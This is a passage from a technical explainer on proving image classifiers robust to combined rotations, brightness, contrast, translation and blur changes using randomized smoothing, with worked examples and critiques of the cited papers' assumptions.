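# Certifying Image Classifiers Against Combined Geometric and Photometric Changes by Randomized Smoothing

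## What a certificate against combined image changes promises

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that gives a picture one label from a fixed list. A classifier can be accurate on ordinary photographs and still change its answer when someone tilts the camera or lengthens the exposure. A robustness certificate is a proof, for one picture, that no change within stated limits will alter the label. One way to obtain such a proof is randomized smoothing, which runs the classifier on many randomly altered copies of the picture, takes the most frequent answer, and uses the vote to calculate how much the picture can be altered without changing that answer.

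Suppose someone may rotate a photograph by up to 30 degrees in either direction and then brighten or darken it by up to 20% of the full pixel range. A classifier should keep the same label for every combination of angle and brightness. In *TSS*, the paper that introduced Transformation-Specific Smoothing, Li, Weber and colleagues (2021) tested a standard network on 500 test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 categories. The network labeled 74.4% of the unaltered photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 40.0% under random rotations within 30 degrees, to 22.4% under random combinations of rotation and brightness, and to 21.2% under attacks that searched for damaging combinations. For their own smoothed classifier, Li and colleagues could prove that 26.8% of the photographs keep their correct label under every combination in the range. That share is modest, but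 no attack within the range can push the smoothed classifier's accuracy on these photographs below it, and it is higher than the standard network's accuracy under the particular attacks they tried.

Two separate certificates, one for rotation and one for brightness, would not cover this case, because the first holds only at the original brightness and the second only at the original angle. Adding up the effects of single changes is not safe either. Bounja and Sakat (2026) showed this for rotation combined with translation (a shift of the whole image) in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*. Software that moves an image has to interpolate between pixels, and the interpolated value changes slope abruptly at each pixel's original position, so it depends on the size of the total displacement there. If two changes displace a pixel by 1 and −1, the total displacement is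 0, but the separate sizes add up to 2. Bounja and Sakat then searched for transformations that change labels on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel color images in ten categories. Transformations that they chose with a model of the joint effect changed 51 labels, while those that they chose from the single effects changed 41. They did not test brightness and offer no certificate, so the result supports only the claim that examining changes one at a time can miss harmful combinations.

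### The threat model

The threat model, meaning the account of what an attacker may do, is deliberately narrow. A chain (two or more image transformations applied one after another in a fixed order) is a deterministic function φ of an image x and a list of parameters a, such as an angle and a brightness shift. The attacker may pick any parameters in a set S that the defender has stated beforehand, and can do nothing else. Editing single pixels, reversing the order of the chain and adding a third transformation all fall outside the model. A certificate for the classifier g at the image x then asserts that

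g(φ(x, a)) = g(x) for every a in S.

In the opening case, S is a rectangle of angles from −30 to 30 degrees and brightness shifts from −0.2 to 0.2, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. The field conventionally speaks of an "attacker", but the proof does not depend on where the parameters come from. A crooked camera mount on a bright day can also produce parameters in S. A real adversary is usually assumed to know the whole network, including its weights, but not the random noise, which the defender draws afresh for each query. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) states this assumption for pixel perturbations.

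Testing cannot replace the proof because angles and brightness levels vary continuously, so S contains infinitely many pairs. The attacker can pick a pair that falls between the tested ones, no matter how fine the grid of tests is.

### The smoothed classifier and its vote

Smoothing starts from a trained network h, called the base classifier, and requires no knowledge of its internals. The defender chooses a smoothing noise, a distribution of random transformation parameters. For brightness, this might be a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation s. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that h gives most often on randomly transformed copies of the input. That is, g(x) is the label y with the largest probability P[h(φ(x, ε)) = y], where ε is the noise. The guarantee applies only to g and does not make h itself any more robust.

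Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the defender has to estimate them. Li and colleagues follow the procedure from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). The defender uses a small batch of noisy copies only to guess the winning label, then counts how often h returns that label on a second, much larger batch. From k successes in n tries, the defender computes p_A, a lower bound on the true frequency. The standard choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which sets p_A to the frequency at which k or more successes would have probability α, an error level usually set to 0.001. The batches have to be separate because a label's count tends to overstate its true frequency in the batch used to pick it.

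The defender also needs p_B, an upper bound on the runner-up's probability. Cohen and colleagues set p_B to 1 − p_A, as if every remaining vote went to the runner-up, and report that this is often close to what happens. If p_A does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains and issues no certificate.

The Clopper–Pearson bound is conservative, so some pictures miss a certificate that a sharper bound would have granted. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, shows that the bound is wrong less often than α allows, most noticeably when p_A is close to 1, and gives a randomized version with an error rate of exactly α.

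### The Gaussian rule

Let a_i be the attacker's change in the i-th parameter and s_i the standard deviation of the noise in that parameter. With Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, the label of g holds as long as

√[(a_1/s_1)² + … + (a_m/s_m)²] < ½ [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

The left side is the normalized length of the attack, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, each measured in units of its own noise. On the right, Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes roughly 1. When p_B = 1 − p_A, the right side simplifies to Φ⁻¹(p_A).

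Cohen and colleagues proved the rule for noise added to every pixel. Li and colleagues extended it to transformation parameters, with a separate noise level for each, as a special case of a more general theorem. This version requires that applying the transformation twice be the same as applying it once with the parameters added together, as with brightness shifts. Rotation doesn't meet this requirement because of interpolation, so it needs an additional step.

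Brightness also shows why the rule is true. If the attacker adds b to every pixel and the smoothed classifier then adds a random ε, each pixel value changes by b + ε. A vote on the attacked picture is therefore the same as a vote on the original picture with noise centered at b instead of 0. When b is small compared with s, the bell curves centered at 0 and b overlap heavily, so the two votes cannot differ much.

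The guarantee must hold for the worst base classifier consistent with p_A. This classifier gives the right label for every shift below some threshold and never above it, so all its correct answers lie on the side the noise moves away from. Once the noise has moved to b, it returns the right label with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − b/s), where Φ is the cumulative probability of the bell curve. By the same argument, the runner-up's probability is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + b/s). The label is guaranteed not to change while the first probability is larger than the second, and rearranging that condition gives the rule.

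### A worked example

*Transformation-Specific Smoothing for Robustness Certification*, a set of slides by Li, Weber and colleagues, uses a picture for which the vote under brightness noise is 80% panda, 15% monkey and 5% cat. Φ⁻¹(0.80) is 0.84 and Φ⁻¹(0.15) is −1.04, so half the difference is 0.94. If the noise level is 0.4, a value Li and colleagues used for brightness on ImageNet, the panda label holds for every brightness shift smaller than 0.94 × 0.4, or about 0.376, in either direction.

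At a shift of 0.2, panda keeps at least 63% of the vote and monkey gets at most 30%. The two bounds meet at 46% when the shift reaches 0.376. At that point the proof no longer guarantees that panda wins, so a certificate for ±40% would narrowly fail. With the cruder choice of p_B = 0.20, the limit drops to about 0.34.

If the noise also moves the image sideways with a standard deviation of 30 pixels, and the vote comes out the same, the rule certifies a brightness shift of up to 0.376 alone or a translation of up to 28 pixels alone. A shift of 0.3 together with a translation of 20 pixels has a normalized length of √(0.75² + 0.67²), or 1.00, and the rule does not certify it, although each part is within its own limit. A shift of 0.2 with a translation of 15 pixels has length 0.71 and is certified. The certified region is an ellipse, so a rectangular set S fits inside it exactly when its corners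 do. The defender therefore only needs to check the largest change in every parameter at once.

### Worst case over parameters, high confidence over votes

The certificate covers even the most damaging parameters in S. The only randomness comes from the noisy copies that the defender drew to estimate p_A. Cohen and colleagues prove for their own setting that, with probability at least 1 − α over those draws, the procedure either abstains or returns a label that holds throughout the certified region. If the estimate of p_A is valid, the certificate holds for every parameter in S at once, so an attacker gains nothing by trying more of them.

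If the procedure overestimates p_A, the certificate for that picture has no support. With α at 0.001, this happens in at most one run in a thousand on average. That rate describes the procedure, and as Voráček points out, a confidence bound guarantees nothing after the fact about any individual estimate. A certificate therefore doesn't mean that this particular panda has a 99.9% chance of being safe. Reading it as a promise that 99.9% of angles and brightness levels are safe would be a worse mistake, because the certificate makes the much stronger claim that all of them within the certified range are safe.

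A picture without a certificate may still be perfectly stable, so Zargarbashi and colleagues describe certificates as sound but not complete. Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier whose smoothed label never changes at any distance, yet whose certified distance can be made arbitrarily close to zero. They also prove that a rule that uses only p_A and p_B cannot certify any larger region, so a better certificate would need more information about the network.

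There is also a practical gap, because the proof covers the exact majority label, while a running system has to estimate that label from a finite number of votes on the image it receives. Near the edge of the certified region, the top two labels' true shares of the vote can be almost equal, and Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can exploit this to make the system abstain at a high rate. The attacker cannot make the system return a wrong label this way, except with the small probability that the voting test allows.

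### Why certificates for small pixel changes do not help

Most work on certified robustness concerns perturbations that are small in the L2 norm, the root of the sum of squared changes over all pixel values. Existing certificates of this kind don't cover a typical brightness change, because its L2 norm is too large. Li and colleagues calculate that brightening an ImageNet picture by 10% is a change of about 38.7 in L2 norm, since all of its roughly 150,000 pixel values change at once. Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet for perturbations of norm up to 0.5, and only 12% for norm up to 3.0. A perturbation of norm 3.0 spread evenly over the picture changes its brightness by less than 1%.

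Certifying the 10% brightness change with pixel noise would take so much noise that no picture would remain to classify. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies received the same label, the bound on p_A would limit the certified norm to about 3.8 times the standard deviation of the noise. Covering a norm of 38.7 would therefore require a standard deviation about ten times the whole range from black to white. Measured as a brightness parameter, the same change has a normalized length of 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Brightness noise only has to protect against changes along one dimension, rather than in every direction of a 150,000-dimensional space.

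### Certified accuracy and benign accuracy

A certificate guarantees that a label is constant, but the label may still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and for which the certificate covers the whole stated parameter range. Benign accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly, so it is never lower than certified accuracy. The accuracy lost to smoothing on unaltered images is the undefended network's accuracy minus the benign accuracy.

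The loss in benign accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered images, varies a good deal with the transformation. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues report a benign accuracy of 72.2% and a certified accuracy of 70.0% for brightness changes of up to 40%. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, the figures are 46.2% and 30.4%. The undefended network has a benign accuracy of 74.4%, so the loss is 2.2 points for brightness and 28.2 points for rotation.

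A published certified accuracy is an approximation, since a few of the certificates behind it may rest on an overestimated p_A. Cohen and colleagues give a formula to correct for this. For a certified accuracy of 70.0% on 500 images with α at 0.001, the formula gives a corrected value of at least 69.2% with 99% confidence. Using a sample of 500 test images introduces a larger error, about four percentage points either way for a figure of 70%.

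## Writing down the chain and how its parameters combine

The Gaussian rule requires parameters to add when the chain is applied twice, as brightness shifts do. In many chains the parameters combine differently, and the right certificate depends on how they combine. To find out, the defender writes down the chain exactly as the system applies it, applies it twice, and looks for parameters that produce the same image in a single application.

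The first application stands for the attacker's change and the second for the smoothing noise. If the attacker picks parameters α and the defender draws ε, the base classifier receives φ(φ(x, α), ε). Li and colleagues call φ resolvable if every α has a resolving function γ_α such that

φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, γ_α(β)) for every image x and every β.

As with brightness, the attack then amounts to replacing the noise ε with γ_α(ε), and the defender can compare the two. The definition also requires γ_α to be smooth, to send different parameters to different values, and to have a Jacobian determinant (the factor by which it stretches small volumes) that is never zero. These conditions let the defender calculate the probability density of the new noise from that of the old. If γ_α(β) is α + β, the transformation is additive, and the Gaussian rule applies directly.

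Whether a transformation is additive can depend on the scale used to measure it. Two contrast factors of 1.2 multiply to 1.44, but their logarithms add. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with an average of its surroundings, weighted by a bell curve, and blurring with radius 3 and then radius 4 is the same as blurring once with radius 5. The squared radii add (9 + 16 = 25), so Li and colleagues use the squared radius as the parameter. This rule is exact only for an ideal bell curve. Software samples the curve at whole pixels and cuts it off at some width, so blurring twice in code only approximately matches a single blur.

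### Contrast with brightness

Li and colleagues write the combination of brightness and contrast as e^k(x + b): add b to every pixel, then multiply by a positive factor e^k. Applying it with (k₁, b₁) and then with (k₂, b₂) gives

e^k₂ [e^k₁(x + b₁) + b₂] = e^(k₁+k₂) [x + b₁ + e^(−k₁) b₂].

The result has the same form, so the chain is resolvable. The contrast parameters add, but the second brightness shift is multiplied by e^(−k₁), so the chain is not additive.

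Suppose an attacker adds 0.1 to a pixel with value 0.4 and multiplies the result by 1.25, which gives 0.625. The noise then adds 0.1, which gives 0.725. A single transformation with factor 1.25 gives the same result with a brightness shift of 0.18, because the second 0.1 is added after the multiplication and so counts as only 0.1/1.25, or 0.08. Adding the two shifts directly would have given a shift of 0.2 and a pixel value of 0.75.

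The attacker's contrast change therefore changes the width of the noise. If the defender draws brightness noise with standard deviation 0.4 and the attacker raises contrast by a factor of 1.25, the effective standard deviation is 0.32. The defender measures p_A at the original width, so the certificate for this chain needs an extra step to correct for the difference.

The parameters combine differently in a system that applies contrast first. Applying (1 + c)x + b twice gives a total brightness shift of (1 + c₂)b₁ + b₂. Because c₂ comes from the noise, the attacker's brightness shift b₁ is multiplied by a random number, and the combined brightness parameter no longer has a bell-curve distribution around a shifted center.

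The two forms describe the same set of image changes, and setting e^k = 1 + c and dividing b by 1 + c converts the second into the first. The conversion changes the shape of the parameter ranges because the converted brightness shift depends on the contrast factor. A shift of 0.4 after contrast corresponds to 0.67 before it if the contrast factor is 0.6, but only to 0.29 if the factor is 1.4. Li and colleagues prove their theorem for e^k(x + b), but their tables of results give ranges for (1 + c)x + b. Anyone comparing their own system with those ranges has to check which form it uses.

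### Scaling with a shift

Scaling followed by a shift has the same algebra, with positions in place of pixel values. A point p pixels to the right of the center moves to sp + t, where s is the scale factor and t the shift. With a factor of 1.2 and a shift of 10 pixels, two applications give

1.2(1.2p + 10) + 10 = 1.44p + 22.

The combined parameters are (1.44, 22). The shift is 22 pixels rather than 20 because the second scaling also enlarges the first shift, from 10 pixels to 12. A point 50 pixels from the center moves to 70 and then to 94, while a factor of 1.44 with a shift of 20 would move it to 92.

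As a map on positions, this chain is resolvable but not additive. Scaling an actual image also requires interpolation, so the rule for combining parameters is no longer exact.

### Rotation and interpolation

Pixel positions combine most simply under rotation, since two turns of 15 degrees move them to the same place as one turn of 30 degrees. Li and colleagues show a picture rotated both ways, and the results look very similar but aren't identical. They differ because the usual interpolation method, called bilinear, computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the four nearest pixels in the old image, and rotating twice repeats this averaging.

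A single row of pixels shows the effect. Shifting the row 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 to the right by half a pixel gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, and another half-pixel shift gives 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25. A single whole-pixel shift needs no averaging and gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. The two half shifts move the bright pixel to the right place on average but smear it over three pixels. No single shift produces the same row, because one interpolated shift can spread a pixel over at most two neighboring pixels.

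Fischer, Baader and Vechev point out in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) that rotating an image by some angle and then back by the same angle does not restore the original. This matters when a system sees only the altered image. If the alteration is a small pixel perturbation, the system can certify a region around the image it received, and a large enough region contains the original. But the original is not among the rotations of a rotated image, so it may have a different label even if the received image keeps its label under every further rotation.

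They also show how hard it can be to recover the original image. In a worked example, they take an image rotated by an unknown angle between 23 and 26 degrees and calculate which original pixel values are consistent with it. Their first pass narrows one pixel's value only to between 0.73 and 1. The range is this wide because it allows for the unknown angle and because the method adds some slack.

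Fischer and colleagues prove a version of the Gaussian rule for transformations that compose exactly. Interpolated rotation does not, so applying the rule to it gives what they call a heuristic guarantee, which is not proved for the actual images. To get a proven guarantee, they bound the pixel distance between an image transformed twice in succession and the same image transformed once, using the sum of the two parameters.

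Li and colleagues instead call rotation differentially resolvable, because any rotated version of a picture can be turned into any other by adding a suitable number to each pixel, and pixel addition is resolvable. Their certificate for rotation therefore combines pixel noise with a bound on how much the pixels can change between one tested angle and the next.

### Three classes of chain

| Class | What two applications give | Examples |
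|---|---|---|
| Additive | One application with the parameters added | Brightness; contrast measured by its logarithm; ideal Gaussian blur measured by its squared radius; whole-pixel translation that wraps around |
| Resolvable but not additive | One application whose parameters follow another rule | Brightness with contrast; gamma with contrast |
| Not resolvable | In general, no single application gives the same image | Rotation or scaling with interpolation, alone or with brightness; brightness followed by gamma; any change followed by clipping |

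A chain can fail to be resolvable for reasons other than interpolation, but gamma correction followed by a contrast change is resolvable. Gamma correction raises each pixel value x to a power g. Two gamma corrections multiply their powers, so gamma alone is additive in log g. Gamma followed by a contrast factor f gives f·x^g, and applying this twice gives f₂·f₁^g₂·x^(g₁g₂), which has the same form.

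Two transformations can each be resolvable while their chain is not. Brightness followed by gamma, (x + b)^g, is an example. Applying it with b = 0 and g = 2, then again with b = 0.1 and g = 1, gives x² + 0.1, which no single b and g reproduce for every x. *General Lipschitz* (Oseledets, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2024) offers a framework for resolvable chains, including those whose resolving functions are too complicated to write in closed form.

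Li and colleagues also classify the chain of brightness, contrast, translation and blur as resolvable. In their resolving function, the contrast parameters, the translations and the squared blur radii add, and only the second brightness is divided by the first contrast factor. This result depends on what happens at the edges of the image, and it isn't exact for the padding they describe.

### The order of the links

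Rotating a picture leaves empty corners, which software commonly fills with black. If the system brightens a picture by 0.2 and then rotates it, the corners are black, but if it rotates first, they end up at 0.2. The rotation that Li and colleagues use blacks out everything outside the largest centered circle, so the order affects about 21% of a square picture. On a color picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the two results differ by an L2 distance of about 36, even though the parameters and the pixels inside the circle are the same.

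Li and colleagues prove their certificate for rotation followed by a brightness change. If the brightness change comes first, the defender can make the two orders equivalent by blacking out the corners again after adding the noise. This step can count as part of the base classifier, because the proof holds for any base classifier. The network then receives the same picture in either order, so one certificate covers both. Blacking out the corners before adding the noise is not enough, because the theorem assumes that the attacker's brightness change reaches every pixel.

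Order can also matter away from the edges. Brightness and contrast changes commute with interpolation, because adjusting pixels and then averaging them gives the same result as averaging first. Gamma changes generally don't commute with interpolation. For example, suppose the gamma change squares each pixel value. Halfway between a pixel at 0 and a pixel at 1, interpolating first gives 0.5, which squares to 0.25. Squaring first leaves both pixels unchanged, so the interpolated value is 0.5.

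Li and colleagues argue that blur, translation and the brightness–contrast change can come in any order in the chain of four changes, because blur depends only on the relative positions of pixels and a translation with reflection padding doesn't change those. That is true in the interior of the image but not near its edge, where reflection padding fills the gap left by a shift with a mirror image of the nearby pixels. For example, a simple blur might give each pixel half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbor's, also with reflection at the ends. On the row 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, blurring and then shifting right by two gives 3, 2, 1.5, 2, 3, while shifting and then blurring gives 2.5, 2, 1.5, 2, 2.5. The resolving function for the whole chain requires the two orders to agree, because it merges the two blurs and the two translations.

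### Clipping, rounding and padding

Anything the system does after adding the noise can count as part of the base classifier, so it doesn't affect how the parameters combine. Steps between the attacker's change and the noise, such as processing in the camera or saving the image to a file, can interfere with this.

Clipping limits pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. Raising a pixel from 0.9 by 0.4 would give 1.3, but clipping reduces it to 1.0, and lowering it by 0.4 then gives 0.6. A pixel that starts at 0.7 also ends at 0.6, so no later step can recover the difference between the two. Without clipping, both pixels would return to their original values.

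Li and colleagues leave clipping out of their threat model. Their brightness certificate covers pictures with pixel values such as 1.3, which an ordinary image file can't store, and doesn't strictly cover the clipped versions. The difference can be large. If a tenth of the values in an ImageNet picture equal 0.9, clipping after a brightness shift of 0.4 puts the picture an L2 distance of about 37 from the unclipped one used in the proof. The algebra remains exact when no pixel value goes past a limit, so clipping doesn't affect a picture with values between 0.1 and 0.9 for brightness shifts of up to 0.1.

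They suggest that anyone who needs clipping could treat the lower and upper cutoffs as extra parameters. This would need more work, because a second cutoff looser than the first changes nothing. Many different second parameters then give the same result, so the resolving function fails the requirement that different parameters lead to different values.

**Eight-bit rounding** has a smaller effect. Image files usually store each color value as one of 256 levels. Halving level 101 gives 50.5, which rounds to 50 or 51, so doubling the result gives 100 or 102 instead of 101. Each rounding moves a value by at most half a level, which adds up over a whole image to an L2 distance of at most 0.11 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on ImageNet. If the rounding errors are spread evenly, the distances are typically about 0.06 and 0.44.

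A certificate can cover rounding error if it also allows for a small pixel perturbation after the main transformation. Li and colleagues provide such certificates for rotation or scaling combined with a brightness change, to cover an attacker who performs the transformation imprecisely. Their experiments allow a perturbation with an L2 norm of up to 0.05, which is slightly less than the typical rounding error on CIFAR-10 and far less than on ImageNet. A defender who wants to cover eight-bit files would have to raise this limit.

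**Padding** can make two successive translations give a different result from one translation by their sum, even when the shifts are whole pixels and need no interpolation. Shifting the row 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 right by two with reflection padding gives 3, 2, 1, 2, 3. Shifting it back gives 1, 2, 3, 2, 1. The shifts add up to zero, but the last two pixels have changed because the first shift pushed the 4 and the 5 off the edge. Shifting the original row right by two twice also gives 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, while a single shift by four gives 5, 4, 3, 2, 1.

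Li and colleagues nevertheless call translation additive with reflection padding but not with black padding. The row above shows that it isn't additive with reflection padding either. It would be additive if the pixels that leave one side came back on the other, since shifting 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 right by two would give 4, 5, 1, 2, 3, and shifting back would restore the original row. The paper doesn't make clear whether their released code reflects the image or wraps it around, so their translation certificates may or may not rest on an exact rule.

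Their definition also rounds each shift to the nearest whole pixel to allow Gaussian noise. Two successive shifts of 0.4 pixels then leave the image unchanged, while a single shift of 0.8 moves it by one pixel. This mismatch doesn't matter if the attacker's shift is a whole number of pixels, because rounding the sum of the shift and the noise then gives the same result as rounding the noise alone and adding the shift.

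A defender can avoid the padding problem by checking whole-pixel translations one at a time, a brute-force approach that Li and colleagues mention for handling black padding. There are only 1,257 such shifts within a distance of 20 pixels. If the chain also includes brightness, the defender would need a separate brightness certificate for each shifted image.

### Why separate certificates do not add up

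Suppose a defender has a certificate for each link and wants to combine them. Let u and v be the attacker's changes in two parameters of an additive chain, each measured in standard deviations of its own noise. If the base classifier gives the right label exactly when u + v < 1, the boundary between right and wrong labels is the diagonal line u + v = 1.

With noise only in u, the base classifier is right 84% of the time, and the Gaussian rule certifies every u smaller than 1. The same holds for v with noise only in v. But near the corner (1, 1), u + v is close to 2, well past the boundary. A classifier with a diagonal boundary can be correct up to a distance R along each axis and still be wrong at (R, R).

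Adding noise to both parameters at once gives the correct answer. The sum of the two noises has a standard deviation of √2, so the vote for the right label falls to 76%. The rule then certifies combinations with a normalized length of up to 0.71, which is exactly the distance from the origin to the diagonal line.

Shrinking each separate range does not solve the problem. For example, suppose a base classifier is wrong only when u and v are both greater than 0.1. When v is 0, it is never wrong, so 100,000 samples with noise in u all get the correct label, which certifies changes in u of up to about 3.8. The same is true of v when u is 0. Yet at (0.2, 0.2), noise in u produces the wrong label 54% of the time, so the classifier smoothed in u is wrong there. No formula that uses only the two separate radii can therefore certify a change in both parameters. More fundamentally, noise in u and noise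 in v define two different smoothed classifiers, and a guarantee for one does not apply to the other.

### A joint certificate for discrete and continuous inputs

The same problem arises when one input is continuous and the other is discrete. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that receive a picture together with a text. Its main example is a filter for harmful memes, where the picture and the caption can each be harmless alone but harmful together. The attacker may change the picture by up to ε in L2 norm and the text by up to d tokens (words or pieces of words).

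The proof by Delattre and colleagues uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a noisy sample under the attacked input divided by its probability under the original. The worst base classifier consistent with p_A is correct on the samples with the lowest ratios, because the attack reduces their probability by the largest factor. When the noise on the picture and the noise on the text are independent, the joint ratio is the product of their separate ratios. A sample with a high ratio for the text can still be classified correctly if its ratio for the picture is low enough. They prove that, in general, no pair of separate limits, one for the picture and one for the text, describes this worst case.

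The counterexample in their paper uses a discrete input with two possible values, whose likelihood ratios are 1 and some large number M. Those ratios can't both be right, because the probabilities under attack would add up to more than 1. The argument still holds with consistent numbers. For example, if the text noise produces a certain word 10% of the time for the original caption and 45% of the time for an altered one, the likelihood ratio is 4.5 when the word appears and 0.61 when it doesn't.

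To calculate the joint guarantee, let r be the size of the change to the picture, σ the standard deviation of the picture noise, p(z) and p′(z) the probabilities of the noisy text z before and after the attack, and γ(z) their ratio p′(z)/p(z). The theorem first finds the one threshold t at which

Σ p(z) Φ(A(z)) = p_A, where A(z) = [r²/2 + σ²(log t − log γ(z))] / (σr).

The sum runs over all noisy texts. The worst-case probability of the right label after the attack is then

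Σ p′(z) Φ(A(z) − r/σ).

In the example, let p_A be 90%. If the attacker changes only the picture, by one standard deviation, the right label keeps at least 61% of the vote. If the attacker changes only the caption, the right label keeps at least 55%. Both are above the threshold of one half. If the attacker makes both changes, the theorem guarantees only 46%, and the label can flip.

The picture noise makes this calculation easier than it would be for text alone. With purely discrete noise, many samples can share the same likelihood ratio, so a single threshold may not match p_A exactly. Continuous noise spreads the ratios out, so there is always exactly one suitable t. Delattre and colleagues also prove that the worst-case probability never rises as the change to the picture grows, so the defender only has to check the largest allowed change to the picture, but still has to find the worst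 of the allowed texts.

In their conference slides, Delattre and colleagues report results for 400 memes whose picture and text are harmful only in combination. Smoothing the picture alone certified an image change of 3.99 and no change to the text, and smoothing the text alone certified a text change of 3.26 and no change to the picture. The corresponding budgets for the joint method were 3.76 and 3.07, each about 6% lower. These budgets are not comparable with those from a majority vote, because the paper certifies only "unsafe" verdicts and requires the smoothed score to stay above a small threshold instead of one half, which makes the certified changes larger.

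The experiments cover memes and tabular data, not chains of image transformations. The theorem could also apply to a chain with one discrete and one continuous parameter, such as a whole-pixel translation that wraps around followed by a brightness shift. Both parameters are additive, so the translation would take the place of the meme's text and the brightness shift would take the place of its picture.

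## Certifying chains of brightness, contrast, translation and blur

For a resolvable chain, an attack α changes the smoothing noise from ε to γ_α(ε), where γ_α is the known resolving function. Li and colleagues use a single vote on the original picture to calculate how far the winning label's share could fall under the changed noise. The calculation uses only the vote result and the two noise distributions, so the defender can test any number of parameter ranges without rerunning the classifier.

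### The general theorem

Let f₀ be the probability density of the original noise and f₁ the density of the changed noise. For every z that γ_α can produce, the change-of-variables formula gives

f₁(z) = f₀(γ_α⁻¹(z)) · |det J(z)|,

where J is the Jacobian of the inverse function γ_α⁻¹. Elsewhere f₁ is zero. The likelihood ratio is Λ(z) = f₁(z)/f₀(z).

As in the joint certificate for pictures and text, the worst base classifier consistent with p_A gives the right label on the noise values with the lowest ratios. Call this set of values S, and write P₀ and P₁ for probabilities under the original and the changed noise. For a share p of the vote, let t be the smallest threshold at which P₀(Λ ≤ t) reaches p. S then contains every value with a ratio below t and none with a ratio above t. If many values have a ratio of exactly t, S takes as many of them as it can while keeping P₀(S) ≤ p. Li and colleagues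 write ξ(p) for the resulting P₁(S), which is the share that remains after the attack. Their theorem guarantees the label if

ξ(p_A) + ξ(1 − p_B) > 1.

The term ξ(p_A) is a lower bound on the winning label's share of the vote after the attack. Any other label had at most p_B of the original vote, so the remaining labels together had at least 1 − p_B. After the attack they still have at least ξ(1 − p_B), so that label has at most 1 − ξ(1 − p_B). The condition therefore requires the winning label's lower bound to exceed every other label's upper bound.

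The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about how best to tell two distributions apart. Suppose a base classifier gives the right label with probability at least p_A. Compared with a classifier that is right exactly on S, it may gain probability by being right on some noise values outside S and lose probability by being wrong on some inside. Under the original noise, the gain is at least as large as the loss. The attack multiplies the gain by at least t and the loss by at most t, so the gain is still at least as large as the loss. Under the attack, the base classifier is therefore right with probability at least P₁(S).

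### Parameters that add

If the chain is additive, f₁ is f₀ shifted by α. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation s_i in the i-th parameter, the logarithm of the ratio is

ln Λ(z) = Σ α_i z_i / s_i² − L²/2,

where L is the normalized length of the attack. This expression is linear in z, so a flat boundary separates low ratios from high ones. The attack moves the center of the noise toward that boundary by L standard deviations, which gives ξ(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − L). Putting this into the theorem's condition yields the Gaussian rule. For translation, L is the distance moved divided by the standard deviation of the noise in each direction.

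Blur needs different noise because its parameter, the squared kernel radius, is never negative. Li and colleagues draw the noise ε from an exponential distribution with mean m, whose density is e^(−z/m)/m for z ≥ 0. An attack that adds blur α changes the total blur from ε to α + ε. The exponential distribution is memoryless, so α + ε has the same distribution as the draws of ε that exceed α. The vote on the attacked picture is therefore the original vote without the copies blurred by less than α.

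A share e^(−α/m) of the copies remains. In the worst case all the wrong votes are among them, so the wrong share grows from 1 − p_A to (1 − p_A)e^(α/m). By the same reasoning, the runner-up's share grows to at most p_B e^(α/m). The label holds as long as

α < −m ln(1 − p_A + p_B).

Suppose that p_A is 0.95, p_B is 0.05 and the mean is 10. An attack with α = 10 leaves 37% of the copies, and the share of wrong votes grows from 5% to at most 13.6%. It can reach one half only when α reaches 23, a kernel radius of 4.8 pixels. The largest blur that Li and colleagues certify on ImageNet has a radius of 6 pixels (α = 36). Certifying it with the same mean requires a p_A above 0.986.

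Li and colleagues also compare noise distributions with the same variance. For a standard deviation of 1 and a p_A of 0.95, the certified limit is 2.30 with exponential noise, 2.13 with a folded Gaussian (the absolute value of Gaussian noise), 1.64 with an ordinary Gaussian and 1.56 with uniform noise. Exponential noise has a higher limit than ordinary Gaussian noise partly because its rule covers only added blur, while the Gaussian rule covers changes in both directions. The comparison assumes that the base classifier reaches the same p_A under every kind of noise. In blur experiments on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST, where p_A came from actual votes, exponential noise still gave a higher average certified radius than uniform or folded Gaussian noise.

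Implementations of the theorem should use the definition of ξ from the proof, because the main statement leaves out the requirement that P₀(S) be at most p. The omission makes no difference for shifted Gaussian noise, where exact ties have probability zero. With exponential noise, all the copies that remain share the same ratio, and dropping the requirement would raise the limit in the example from 23 to 30. A limit of 30 would be wrong, since at α = 25 the wrong votes can already make up 61% of the total.

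The number in brackets after "Exp" is the mean of the noise in the rule, but one divided by the mean in the tables of noise levels, so Exp(1/10) in the tables denotes noise with a mean of 10.

### Brightness with contrast

For the chain e^k(x + b), the contrast noise has standard deviation σ and the brightness noise has standard deviation τ. An attack (k, b) moves the center of the noise from (0, 0) to (k, b) and changes the standard deviation of the brightness noise from τ to e^(−k)τ. This second change adds a term in the square of the brightness noise to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so the boundary between low and high ratios is a parabola. The probability that a two-dimensional Gaussian assigns to one side of a parabola has no simple formula, and Li and colleagues call the resulting expressions analytically intractable.

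They avoid the problem by changing the noise in two steps. They first rescale the brightness noise to its new width, keeping it centered at zero, and then shift the center to (k, b).

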